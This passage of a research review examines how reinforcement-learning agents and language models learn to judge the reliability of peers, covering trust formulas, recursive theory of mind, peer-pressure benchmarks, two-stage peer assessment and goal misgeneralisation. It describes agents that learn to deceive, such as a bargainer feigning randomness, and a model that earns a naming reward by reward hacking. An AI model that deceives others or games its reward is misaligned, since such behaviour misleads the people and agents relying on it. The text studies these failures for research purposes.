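Here, s measures how supportive the latest outcome was, d measures how harmful or unfair it was, T is the current trust and T̄ is a longer-term average. If trust is above 0.5 and the situation seems stable, the agent mostly uses the actions that have worked so far; otherwise it experiments more.

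Chen and colleagues designed most of the trust mechanism, including the formula, the thresholds and the criteria for counting an event as supportive or harmful, such as how much food remains. The agent learns which actions earn reward, but its level of trust changes with experience only as the formula prescribes. Cooperation, however, emerges even though the agents receive no reward for it.

In one experiment, four agents lived on the floors of a tower while a platform carried four portions of food down from the top. Each agent could take up to two portions, was rewarded for what it ate and lost a point if it starved. The experimenters reshuffled the floors after every round. With the trust mechanism, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent, whereas two standard learning algorithms never reached stable cooperation. The rate was high from the start of training, so the formula and its starting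 values may have contributed more than learning did. But the starting values alone can't explain how the agents recovered, over about 3,000 episodes, after the experimenters forced them all to be greedy for 200 episodes.

A hungry agent at the bottom of the tower doesn't know who took the food, so its trust applies to the situation rather than to a particular peer. Chen and colleagues designed it this way because players in many games are anonymous. The trust value is therefore not a belief about reliability, since it doesn't distinguish good peers from bad ones.

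### Peers with a reason to mislead

Trust values summarise a peer's past behaviour, but a peer that benefits from misleading the agent may change its behaviour according to what it expects the agent to conclude. To anticipate this, the agent needs a recursive model, which represents both the peer and the peer's model of the agent.

Schulz, Alon and colleagues, in *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, studied a buyer and a seller that each had a model of the other. The seller could exploit what the buyer's actions revealed about its preferences. Neither agent was rewarded for lying or for suspicion. Even so, buyers that reasoned about the seller acted in ways that revealed less about their preferences, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore the buyers' signals.

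In an example with invented prices, two thirds of buyers are keen and value an item at 10, while the rest are casual and value it at 6. The seller first offers one item at a fixed price of 7, then sets its own price for three more.

A keen buyer that doesn't think about the seller accepts the first offer, and a casual buyer refuses it. A seller that expects this then charges 9 per item to buyers that accepted and 5 to buyers that refused. A keen buyer that accepts gains 3 on the first item and 1 on each of the three later items, or 6 in total. But if it anticipates the seller's reasoning, it can refuse the first offer, pass for a casual buyer and gain 5 on each of the later items, or 15 in total.

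Now every buyer refuses, and a seller that models the scheming buyer can see that refusals carry no information. If it charged 5, everyone would buy and it would earn 15 per buyer. If it charged 9, only keen buyers would pay, but it would earn an average of ⅔ × 27 = 18 per buyer, so it ignores refusals and charges everyone 9.

| Keen buyer | Seller | Keen buyer's gain | Casual buyer's gain | Seller's average income |
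|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Believes refusals | 6 | 3 | 27.7 |
| Refuses, to seem casual | Believes refusals | 15 | 3 | 15.0 |
| Refuses, to seem casual | Ignores refusals | 3 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Accepts, since refusing no longer helps | Ignores refusals | 6 | 0 | 22.7 |

In the last row, the buyer reasons one step further and stops hiding. Its refusals are honest again, so a seller that realised this would do better to believe them. Each step of reasoning responds to the previous one, and the process has no natural end.

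The seller's scepticism harms casual buyers, even though they were honest throughout. It also isn't always worthwhile, since the seller would earn more by charging everyone 5 if fewer than five buyers in nine were keen. The reliability of a refusal as a sign of a casual buyer falls from 1 to ⅓ as soon as keen buyers start to scheme, although nobody's tastes have changed. A seller that relied on past refusals would notice the change only after losing money.

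### When the peer reasons more deeply

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) examines a built-in limit of recursive models. In the usual framework, an agent assumes that its peer reasons one level less deeply than it does. If the peer instead reasons one level more deeply, the peer's model contains a complete model of the agent. To represent that peer, the agent would have to represent itself, including its own model of the peer, and so on without end. A designer can give the agent another level, but a peer that reasons one level deeper still will have the same advantage.

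Alon and colleagues show what the agent loses in a repeated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or is a simple self-interested bargainer. The receiver should reject low offers from a bargainer, because the bargainer will then offer more. Rejection doesn't raise a random sender's offers, so the receiver should accept all of them.

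A sender that can simulate this reasoning pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested bargainer would be unlikely to make, and then offers very little. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the low ones don't expose the pretence. The receiver correctly updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the possibilities it considers don't include a sender that simulates its reasoning. It goes on accepting the low offers, and the sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects.

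The receiver can't work out what such a sender is doing, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give it a way to simulate each type of sender it knows about and compare the results with what has happened. It checks whether the pattern of offers is typical of that type and whether its own total earnings are in the expected range. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its model and refuses all further offers. This hurts both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusal and so have a reason to avoid provoking it.

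With this mechanism, the deceptive sender still pretended to be random, but had to make more varied and generous offers to keep up the pretence. In Alon and colleagues' examples, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. Against a sender willing to keep a small share, the mechanism's best settings roughly doubled the receiver's earnings. A more demanding sender usually triggered the refusals, and both sides lost.

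The alarm also goes off when nobody is cheating. With a sender that was random, the receiver wrongly broke off in nearly every game at the strictest settings and in somewhat under half at the loosest. Even at the loosest settings, its average earnings fell from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round. Alon and colleagues describe the mechanism as overly aggressive and compare its false alarms to paranoia. The mechanism also treats any mismatch as the sign of a peer that reasons more deeply, but a mismatch could also come from an honest mistake by the peer or a flaw in the agent's model of ordinary peers.

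### What built-in models cost

Every peer model in this section depends on assumptions about the peers. The bargaining receiver was designed as if its list of possible sender types were complete. One version of the SymmToM agents was built on the assumption that others always say the most useful thing, which is often false while those others are still learning. If a hand-written assumption is wrong, it stays wrong until someone notices. A trained network's assumptions come from the mix of peers it trained with, so the designer can change them by training it with a different mix.

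The policy may also make little use of the module. Oguntola and colleagues' network gave the policy both its stated beliefs and a compressed copy of its other observations. If that copy contained the same information, the policy could ignore the stated beliefs, and someone reading them would learn nothing about why the agent acted. Oguntola and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for any overlap in information between the two. The same risk applies to language models that write down how far they trust a peer before answering.

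In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a successor to ToMnet with a stricter design. Their network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is heading for. Some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, having been trained on their true values from the simulator. Its final stage receives only these estimates and the pedestrian's current path, so any information about the pedestrian's history must come through the estimates. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, this network identified 52 per cent of destinations from complete paths, compared with 44 per cent for a network with the same training signals but no restriction on its final stage.

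Yet the belief estimates contributed very little. When Doering and colleagues trained a version without them, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's, while removing the preferences reduced accuracy substantially. When they edited the estimates directly, replacing a pedestrian's preferences shifted the predicted destinations by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as "believed closed" lowered its predicted probability by only about 2 points, although a simulated pedestrian never walks to a place it believes is closed. At most five of the 24 places were closed in any pedestrian's mind, and the network was poor at identifying which, so relying on that information could improve the final stage's predictions only slightly during training.

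## Language models trained to use a peer's track record

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It may write that one peer is more trustworthy than another and then give an answer that doesn't depend on that judgment, much as Doering and colleagues' network made little use of its belief estimates.

Researchers usually study this with a quiz. The prompt shows the model how several peers answered earlier questions, then a new question and the peers' answers to it. The model writes out its reasoning and gives its own answer, and it earns a reward only if that answer is correct. The prompt contains the peers' whole record, so the model doesn't need a recurrent hidden state to remember it. Unlike an agent in the box task, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about experts, liars and reputations before reward training starts. If it uses the record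 afterwards, reward may only have strengthened an ability it already had.

The two main studies trained their models with an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the full text of the correct answers, including any remarks about the peers, whether or not those remarks affected the answer.

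### Quizzes that test social pressure

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, presented a benchmark called KAIROS, which builds a separate quiz for each model. They first ask the model every question without peers and record its answers. They then add three to six simulated peers and four earlier rounds. In the new round, each peer behaves at random in one of three ways:

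- It supports the model by repeating the model's original answer.
- It opposes the model with the most plausible of the other wrong answers.
- It opposes the model with the correct answer if the model was wrong, or with an implausible wrong answer if the model was right.

Each quiz also has a "trust level", which is the share of earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model. The level measures agreement, not accuracy, so peers with a trust level of 100 per cent have repeated all of the model's past mistakes. The version published in 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses the word "rapport" instead, which fits better.

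The trust level doesn't affect how the peers behave in the new round. If a question has at least three options, each peer is right one time in three. When the model's original answer was right, only the supporters are right, and when it was wrong, only peers of the third kind are. A model trained on such quizzes would therefore do best to ignore the record, but the models tested didn't ignore it. As the trust level rose from 0 to 100, Qwen 2.5-14B's score for keeping a correct answer against a plausible wrong one fell from 67.5 to 54.0. KAIROS therefore measures how well a model withstands social pressure, but it can't show whether a model makes good use of a good record.

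Song and colleagues use three measures. Resistance, R, is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct when the model sees its peers. Utility, U, is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. If the model's accuracy alone is p, its accuracy with peers is

pR + (1 − p)U,

and robustness is the relative change from p to this new accuracy.

Robustness depends on how accurate a model is without peers as well as on how it reacts to them. For example, suppose a model keeps 85 per cent of its correct answers when it has peers (R = 0.85) and corrects 25 per cent of its wrong ones (U = 0.25). If its accuracy alone is 0.50, it scores 0.55 with peers, a relative gain of 10 per cent. If training raises its accuracy alone to 0.70 without changing R or U, it scores 0.67 with peers, a relative loss of 4 per cent, because it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones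 to correct.

The experiments covered five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Reward training with peers in the prompt raised average accuracy from 57 to 66 per cent when the models were tested without peers, and from 52 to 61 per cent when they were tested with them. Song and colleagues conclude that this training gave the best overall results but made models less robust. Their averages hardly support the claim about robustness. Before training, the models lost 7.7 per cent of their accuracy when they saw peers, and after training with peers they lost 7.3 per cent.

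The loss of robustness is much clearer in models trained by reward without peers. On a set of logic problems, Qwen 2.5-7B trained this way scored 83.5 per cent alone but 65.3 per cent with peers. The same model trained with peers scored 76.7 per cent alone and 74.3 per cent with peers. The published version is also more favourable, concluding that carefully configured reward training improves both accuracy and robustness in smaller models.

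### Swapping the reliable and unreliable peers

In the first experiments of *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models the track records of two peers. One peer had answered all five earlier questions correctly, and the other had answered all five wrongly. During training, the reliable peer was also right about the new question, so a model could score 100 per cent by identifying that peer and copying its answer.

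The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on mathematics and programming problems. In one condition the peers gave only their answers to the new question, and in another they also gave their reasoning. After training, the researchers ran two further tests. In the role-swap test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the correct one. In the all-wrong test, both peers were wrong. The last column of the table gives the scores of models trained and tested without peers.

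| Model and problems | Peers show | Normal | Roles swapped | Both wrong | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, mathematics | Reasoning too | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answers | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama, mathematics | Reasoning too | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen, programming | Answers | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% | 63.5% |
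| Qwen, programming | Reasoning too | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama, programming | Answers | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama, programming | Reasoning too | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% | 43.2% |

The swap is a dissociation test because following the peer with the better record now means rejecting the better answer. Zhou and colleagues reason that a model that relied on the record would follow the wrong peer and score much worse. Scores changed little, so they conclude that the models had learned almost nothing from the record about whom to trust.

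Suppose a model follows the peer with the better record on a fraction h of the questions, and judges the rest by their content equally well in both tests. Following the record always gives the correct answer in the normal test and the wrong one after the swap, so the difference between the two scores is h. For Qwen on mathematics with reasoning shown, h is 86.5 − 81.1, or about 5 per cent.

That estimate appears to rest on only 37 mathematics problems, judging by the percentages. Qwen would have solved 32 of them normally, 30 after the swap and 18 when both peers were wrong. The drop of two problems after the swap could easily be chance, and a score of 30 out of 37 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66 to 91 per cent. The programming scores are consistent with a set of 74 problems.

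Combining the two models' results gives stronger support for the inference. When the peers showed their reasoning, the models together gave 190 correct answers out of 222 both in the normal test and after the swap. When the peers showed only their answers, the total fell from 143 to 130 after the swap, so the models may have made slight use of the record when they had less other information.

### Whether the models checked the reasoning

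The swap shows that the models made little use of the track record, but it can't show whether they relied on superficial cues in the current round, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, or carefully checked each peer's reasoning. The swap would also have little effect on a model that checked the reasoning, because the correct argument is still there.

The all-wrong test helps separate these possibilities. A model that always adopts one of the two answers would score zero, while one that recognised both arguments as wrong would have to solve the problem itself and would score about as well as it does alone.

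When the peers showed only their answers, the models scored close to zero. Qwen solved 2 of the 37 mathematics problems, while a version trained without peers solved 24. During training, one of the two answers offered was always correct, so the model only had to choose between them and had little reason to solve the problems itself.

The results are less clear when peers show their reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen solved 18 problems, well below the 24 it could reach when trained without peers but close to the 19 it solved alone before any reward training. It could have rejected most of the wrong arguments and relied on an ability that training with peers had never improved. This explanation doesn't fit the programming results, where Qwen solved only 24 of 74 problems when both peers were wrong, compared with 49 alone before training. There, the wrong arguments must have misled it often.

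The model probably compares the two arguments and takes the more convincing one, which works well as long as one of them is right. Some of this may be real checking, since an error is easier to notice next to a correct solution. Testing the same trained model without peers would show how much of the drop comes from bad advice and how much from poor problem-solving.

### Judging the peers before seeing the question

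Zhou and colleagues tried to make the models use the record by splitting the task into two stages. The model first sees only the earlier rounds and writes an assessment of each peer. It then receives this assessment, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record. Because the model writes the assessment before it sees the new question, it can't base the assessment on who seems right about that question.

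This helped even without training. On programming problems where the models saw only the peers' answers, Qwen rose from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent and Llama from 37.8 to 63.5 per cent.

The researchers then compared two ways of rewarding the assessment. An outcome reward gives both stages credit only if the final answer is correct. This signal is indirect because a model can assess its peers badly and still solve the problem, or assess them well and then make a mistake. With what the researchers call a peer recognition reward, the model has to end its assessment by naming the most reliable peer, and the first stage earns 1 if the name is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's results with each method.

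| Training | Mathematics, answers | Mathematics, reasoning | Programming, answers | Programming, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, outcome reward | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, outcome and naming rewards | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, outcome reward | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, naming reward for the first | 81.1% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

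Splitting the task into two stages without the naming reward brought modest gains, and in two cases the model solved only one more problem. Adding the naming reward improved every score.

Without the split, the naming reward made every score worse. A model that sees everything at once can pick the current answer that looks right and name the peer who gave it. The reliable peer is always right during training, so this earns the naming reward without using the peers' track records. Zhou and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning the model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

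*AVCORP* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with language models trained to detect deceptive players in a group. Two of the original rewards reached their maximum even though the model had not identified the Evil players, so rewarding a model for expressing suspicion is evidently not enough to make the suspicion accurate. The revised rewards depend on whether the model classifies each player correctly and suspects the Evil players most.

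The naming reward requires the designer to know which peer is reliable. A model trained with it has an explicit peer model, so its success doesn't show that a belief about reliability can emerge from task reward. The two-stage version with only an outcome reward comes closer to showing this, but the designer still instructs the model to assess its peers.

### Larger tests and harder questions

The main evaluation used four peers, one of which was reliable. In the "natural" setting, the peers were four different language models, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. In the "adversarial" setting, a single model played all four peers and argued confidently for one correct answer and three wrong ones, so confidence did not indicate which answer was correct. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. The test sets had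 90 and 40 questions, respectively.

In the adversarial setting with only answers shown, Qwen 3-4B scored 70.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro after training without the record. With two stages, it scored 85.6 per cent with the outcome reward and 82.2 per cent with the naming reward. Both scores were higher than the 75.6 per cent that the much larger Qwen 3-30B scored without the record or the training.

The advantage of the naming reward was less consistent here. Across the two trained models, both settings and both sets of questions, it did better than the outcome reward in nine of sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in two. Training also did not always help. In the natural setting with only answers shown, Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro with the two-stage instructions alone, but 71.1 per cent after training with the naming reward.

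The task is also difficult because the prompts list the peers' earlier answers without marking which were correct, so the model has to grade them itself to assess a peer. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer at least 96 per cent of the time, and Qwen 3-8B more than 80 per cent. On the harder GPQA questions, their rates fell to between 40 and 53 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Larger models not trained for the task still reached at least 85 per cent.

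The smaller models probably could have done better. Qwen 3-8B answers 52.5 per cent of GPQA questions correctly by itself. Suppose it answered the five old questions at that rate, the four peers always chose four different options, and it named the peer it agreed with most often. It would then name the reliable peer about 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 40 to 42 per cent it achieved. This may be because the model judges the old answers without working through the questions.

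### From naming a peer to following it

Zhou and colleagues repeated the role-swap test with the two-stage method, and this time scores fell sharply. On MMLU-Pro with only answers shown, Gemini 3 Flash, writing a free-form assessment, fell from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent. By the earlier calculation, about half of its answers depended on the record. The trained Qwen 3-4B fell from 85.6 to 62.2 per cent.

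Models that identify the reliable peer equally well can still differ in how much they rely on it. When they had to name the reliable peer, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5-mini 98.9 per cent. After the swap, Gemini's score fell by 31 percentage points and GPT-5-mini's by only 9. GPT-5-mini usually answered from its own judgement of the question instead of following the reliable peer.

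It is unclear which of them behaved better. The counting formula for a peer of unknown quality gives a peer with five right answers and no wrong ones an estimated reliability of 6/7, or 0.857. Gemini alone answers 85.6 per cent of these questions correctly, so when it disagrees with such a peer, the two are about equally likely to be right. A weaker model such as Qwen 3-4B, which scores 70 per cent alone, should usually follow the peer. A large drop after the swap is therefore evidence that a model uses the record, and isn't necessarily a fault.

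The harm from trusting peers is clearer when every peer is wrong. In that test, on adversarial GPQA questions with only the peers' answers shown, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5 per cent when it had no record of its peers, but 35.0 per cent after it had assessed them and named the most reliable one. When the second stage also included the model's own independent reasoning about the question, the score rose to 55.0 per cent, still well below the score with no record.

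Zhou and colleagues suggest that training should also include misleading peers. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which small language models debated school mathematics problems with a partner that learned to mislead them. These models finished training slightly less accurate than models trained with an ordinary partner, but they did better with new partners. The researchers report one training run per setting because such training is expensive. The models may have become more sceptical of everyone, which would help against a misleading partner without requiring them to judge who is reliable.

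### Newer and larger models

Several studies from later in 2026 tested larger models that had not been trained specifically to use a record, and suggest that the strongest already change their behaviour in response to a peer's history. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), models played repeated games with a scripted teammate and could spend part of a limited budget on checking its work. The four more capable of the six models checked a reliable teammate 60 to 85 per cent less than versions of themselves that carried nothing over from earlier games. They checked more again after the teammate failed. The smaller models showed little or no such change.

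A model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still make a poor decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three successive choices about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt gives the rules for the partner's performance and the cost of each action, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios (97 per cent), and the other six models did so in 56 to 82 per cent.

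In one scenario, the models had to choose a contract. The basic contract was cheapest after the partner had succeeded, and a contract that paid for performance was better after it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models updated their estimates of the partner in the right direction but bought too much protection each time.

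The models also tested their partner too often. In 32 scenarios, a test cost more than it was worth, but Gemini 3.8 Flash ran one in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average. The equivalent in the box task would be paying to look inside a box when the peer's record already makes the choice clear. Chu and Huang would have missed most of these errors if they had only checked whether the models responded to evidence.

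A record can also be out of date. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a memory of how often each peer has been correct, which a central model consults to choose whose answer to use. The memory helped the model adjust when the peers' reliability clearly shifted. But when half of the record supported the old preference and half the new one, the memory could lead the model to favour the wrong peer. A simple count of right and wrong answers has the same weakness.

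Even an accurate record may not lead to better answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six copies of a language model one passage and asked them questions that required two particular passages. The same two agents always received the useful passages, so the peers differed in how informed they were rather than in competence. A separate bandit algorithm chose whom each agent consulted and learned from the quality of the agent's revised answer.

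After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased the algorithm's memory of what it had learned, then continued with 40 new questions. Agents that kept the memory consulted peers that held useful passages more often than agents whose memory was erased, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma-4-31B. Their final scores differed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, respectively, neither distinguishable from zero over 12 repetitions. With Qwen3-32B, agents that kept the memory also saw more answers that were better than their own, so at least some of the benefit was probably lost when they revised their answers.

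Chu and colleagues then gave the useful passages to two different agents, which made the memory misleading. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, they estimated that this switch worsened the memory's effect on the final score by 1.4 points, but the uncertainty ranged from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better. If agents gain little from consulting the right peer, an outdated memory that directs them to the wrong one will also do little measurable harm.

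## Testing whether the learned behaviour is the intended one

Bhoopchand and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, trained beside a nearly perfect expert, is one of the clearest examples of an agent learning the wrong thing from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the coloured spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert and losing reward. It scored far worse than a player that moved at random, although it could have scored about zero by standing still.

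The designers wanted the agent to follow its partner at first, but to explore and find the right order itself once the partner had led it to a wrong sphere and it had lost reward. The agent had the information to do this, because its observations included the reward it had just received. But it learned to keep following its partner regardless of these losses.

The expert was always right in training, so an agent that would have abandoned a bad partner took the same path and earned the same reward as one that would follow anybody. An agent following the expert also rarely lost points, so it had little chance to learn what losing points implies about the partner.

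Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. It occurs when an agent trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. In training, this unintended behaviour earned just as much reward as the intended one. The word "goal" describes only behaviour here, and the definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal or want anything. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. To show a failure of skill for contrast, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent following the anti-expert still found its way around every obstacle.

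The anti-expert experiment shows that the agent did not act on its partner's record. It can't show whether the agent had no estimate of its partner's reliability or had one that didn't affect its movements.

### When training produces the wrong rule

Shah and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of partners, but a result by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, implies that including a few bad ones may not be enough. Suppose each episode's reward is between 0 and 1, and training brings the agent within 0.05 of the best possible average. If anti-experts appear in 2 per cent of episodes, following everyone lowers the average by at most 0.02, so the trained agent may still follow everyone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of episodes that distinguish the two rules is no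 larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. When the mazes were sampled at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10 per cent of them. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1 per cent of mazes was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese.

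Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success when they chose training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and what the agent earned there. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the method selects such mazes more often. With the strongest version, the agent learned the intended behaviour even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the rules, but this version required the best possible score for each maze as an input. Versions that estimated this score were less reliable, and in a third task one of them did worse than random sampling. An agent that follows everyone would have high regret with an anti-expert, so the same method should pair it with anti-experts more often.

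Which wrong rule an agent learns is also partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to reach another. They tested each agent on pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. They fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new feature of the second goal.

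These agents had no peers, but if the results carry over to agents that do, an agent that first trains with good peers may keep copying its peers after bad ones arrive. It may also judge peers by a conspicuous costume rather than by their track record, because it can see the costume at every step but has to remember the track record.

### What reward can hide

Total reward is weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended behaviour. The sphere-following agent's high training score showed that it could navigate, follow and remember a route, but not how it would respond to a bad guide.

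Researchers often choose a task because people would solve it by thinking about other minds. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that training does not require an agent to solve it the same way, and that the agent will learn a shortcut if one earns the reward. Their main example is a food task from Labash and colleagues, in which a subordinate agent can succeed by following a short geometric rule.

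Aru and colleagues describe possible shortcuts in several other tasks. An agent that seems to predict whether its opponent will cooperate may only be repeating the opponent's last move. Agents playing Hanabi, a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own, may seem to reason about one another's beliefs when they have only learned statistical regularities in the play. Aru and colleagues don't show that any agent used these shortcuts. They doubt that a harder task would solve the problem, since Hanabi is already hard. They recommend training agents in varied, open-ended worlds and examining the networks directly.

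Total reward is more informative when it is compared between agents. Kovač and colleagues hid the peer from one of their agents, and the fall in reward showed how much the peer mattered. The sphere-following agent would also show a large fall, because it depended almost completely on its partner. The comparison can therefore show that an agent uses its peer, but not that it judges the peer's reliability.

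### Cases where the rules disagree

A dissociation test, such as the anti-expert or the role swap that Zhou and colleagues used with language models, can show that an agent isn't using a particular rule. Its main weakness is that it excludes only the rules the experimenter has thought of. For example, an agent that stopped following the anti-expert might be judging its partner by results, or it might have learned to explore after any loss, whoever caused it.

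The agent must also remain competent in the test. If the sphere-following agent had wandered aimlessly when paired with the anti-expert, the experiment would have shown little about what it had learned. Shah and colleagues' upside-down view, for example, was too disruptive to show which of two rules the agent had learned.

An agent's behaviour can also fall between the intended rule and an unintended one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples in a gridworld while monsters chased it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The intended policy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples afterwards. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields worked just as well. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters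 had gone, though it didn't ignore apples completely. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step ones. Experimenters should therefore report how often an agent follows each rule instead of whether it passed the test.

### New peers and new decisions

Agents that train together can come to depend on one another's habits. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, Matiisen and colleagues (2022) studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. After ordinary training, the agents covered all three landmarks in 55 per cent of episodes. The researchers then replaced two of them with agents that each always went to its own fixed landmark. The third agent only had to take the remaining landmark, but the success rate fell to 31 per cent.

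Results varied widely around the average. The trained agents had divided the landmarks among themselves, and in one training run one of them went to the same landmark in 99 per cent of episodes. An agent did very well with the Sheldons if the landmark they left free was its favourite, and very badly if it was its least favourite. Matiisen and colleagues largely prevented this by shuffling the order in which each agent's observations listed the others, so that no agent could rely on a fixed partner's habits. Agents trained this way succeeded in 43 per cent of episodes with one another and 40 per cent with the Sheldons.

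Transfer to new peers is good evidence that an agent has not just memorised its old ones, but weaker evidence that it forms beliefs about the new ones. An agent could work well with the Sheldons by heading for whichever landmark nobody else is approaching, without remembering what either of them did before.

A harder test is to have the agent make a new kind of decision, such as which of two peers to consult. Success suggests that the agent has stored an estimate of each peer's reliability that it can use beyond the decision it was trained on. An agent that fails may still have the estimate but perform badly because the situation is unfamiliar, as happened with the separately trained cooks in the study by Gessler and colleagues.

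### Reading a peer's intentions from the network

Matiisen and colleagues also looked inside the networks for information about the other agents. They recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict, at each of the 25 time steps, which landmark another agent would finally cover. They used the shuffled agents because, with the ordinary ones, a probe could score well just by always naming an agent's favourite landmark.

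Probes on the first hidden layer identified the other agents' destinations correctly 55 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the time step, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Probes on the raw observations did worse. The network had therefore transformed its input so that the destinations were easier to read, although its reward had no term for them. Probes on the second layer, closer to the agent's own action, were less accurate, and probes on the action itself were close to chance.

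The networks had no memory, so they must have computed these destinations from a single view of the scene. The probes beat chance even at the first step, possibly because agents tend to go to the nearest landmark. They may therefore have read something closer to which agent was nearest to which landmark than to an assessment of any particular agent. Matiisen and colleagues point out that an agent only needs to predict whether its own landmark will be free, and suggest this as a reason the probes never reached 100 per cent.

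The comparison with raw observations addresses the common objection that a probe may compute the estimate itself instead of reading it from the network. A linear probe can compute little on its own, and this one did better on the network's activations than on the observations. But a network can also hold information that its task doesn't require, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent with a single training partner did. A probe alone is therefore weaker evidence that an agent uses an estimate than a good transfer test is. Probes are mainly useful for suggesting what to change in a causal intervention.

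### Changing what the network has stored

In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes the network's internal state and checks whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The best demonstration in a reward-trained agent is by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025). In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent that played Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck.

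They worked in three steps:

1. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, whether the agent would step onto it later and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board.
2. They examined how the readings developed within an episode. The readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.
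3. They changed the routes. In specially built levels with a short and a long way to the goal, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for a first move along the long one.

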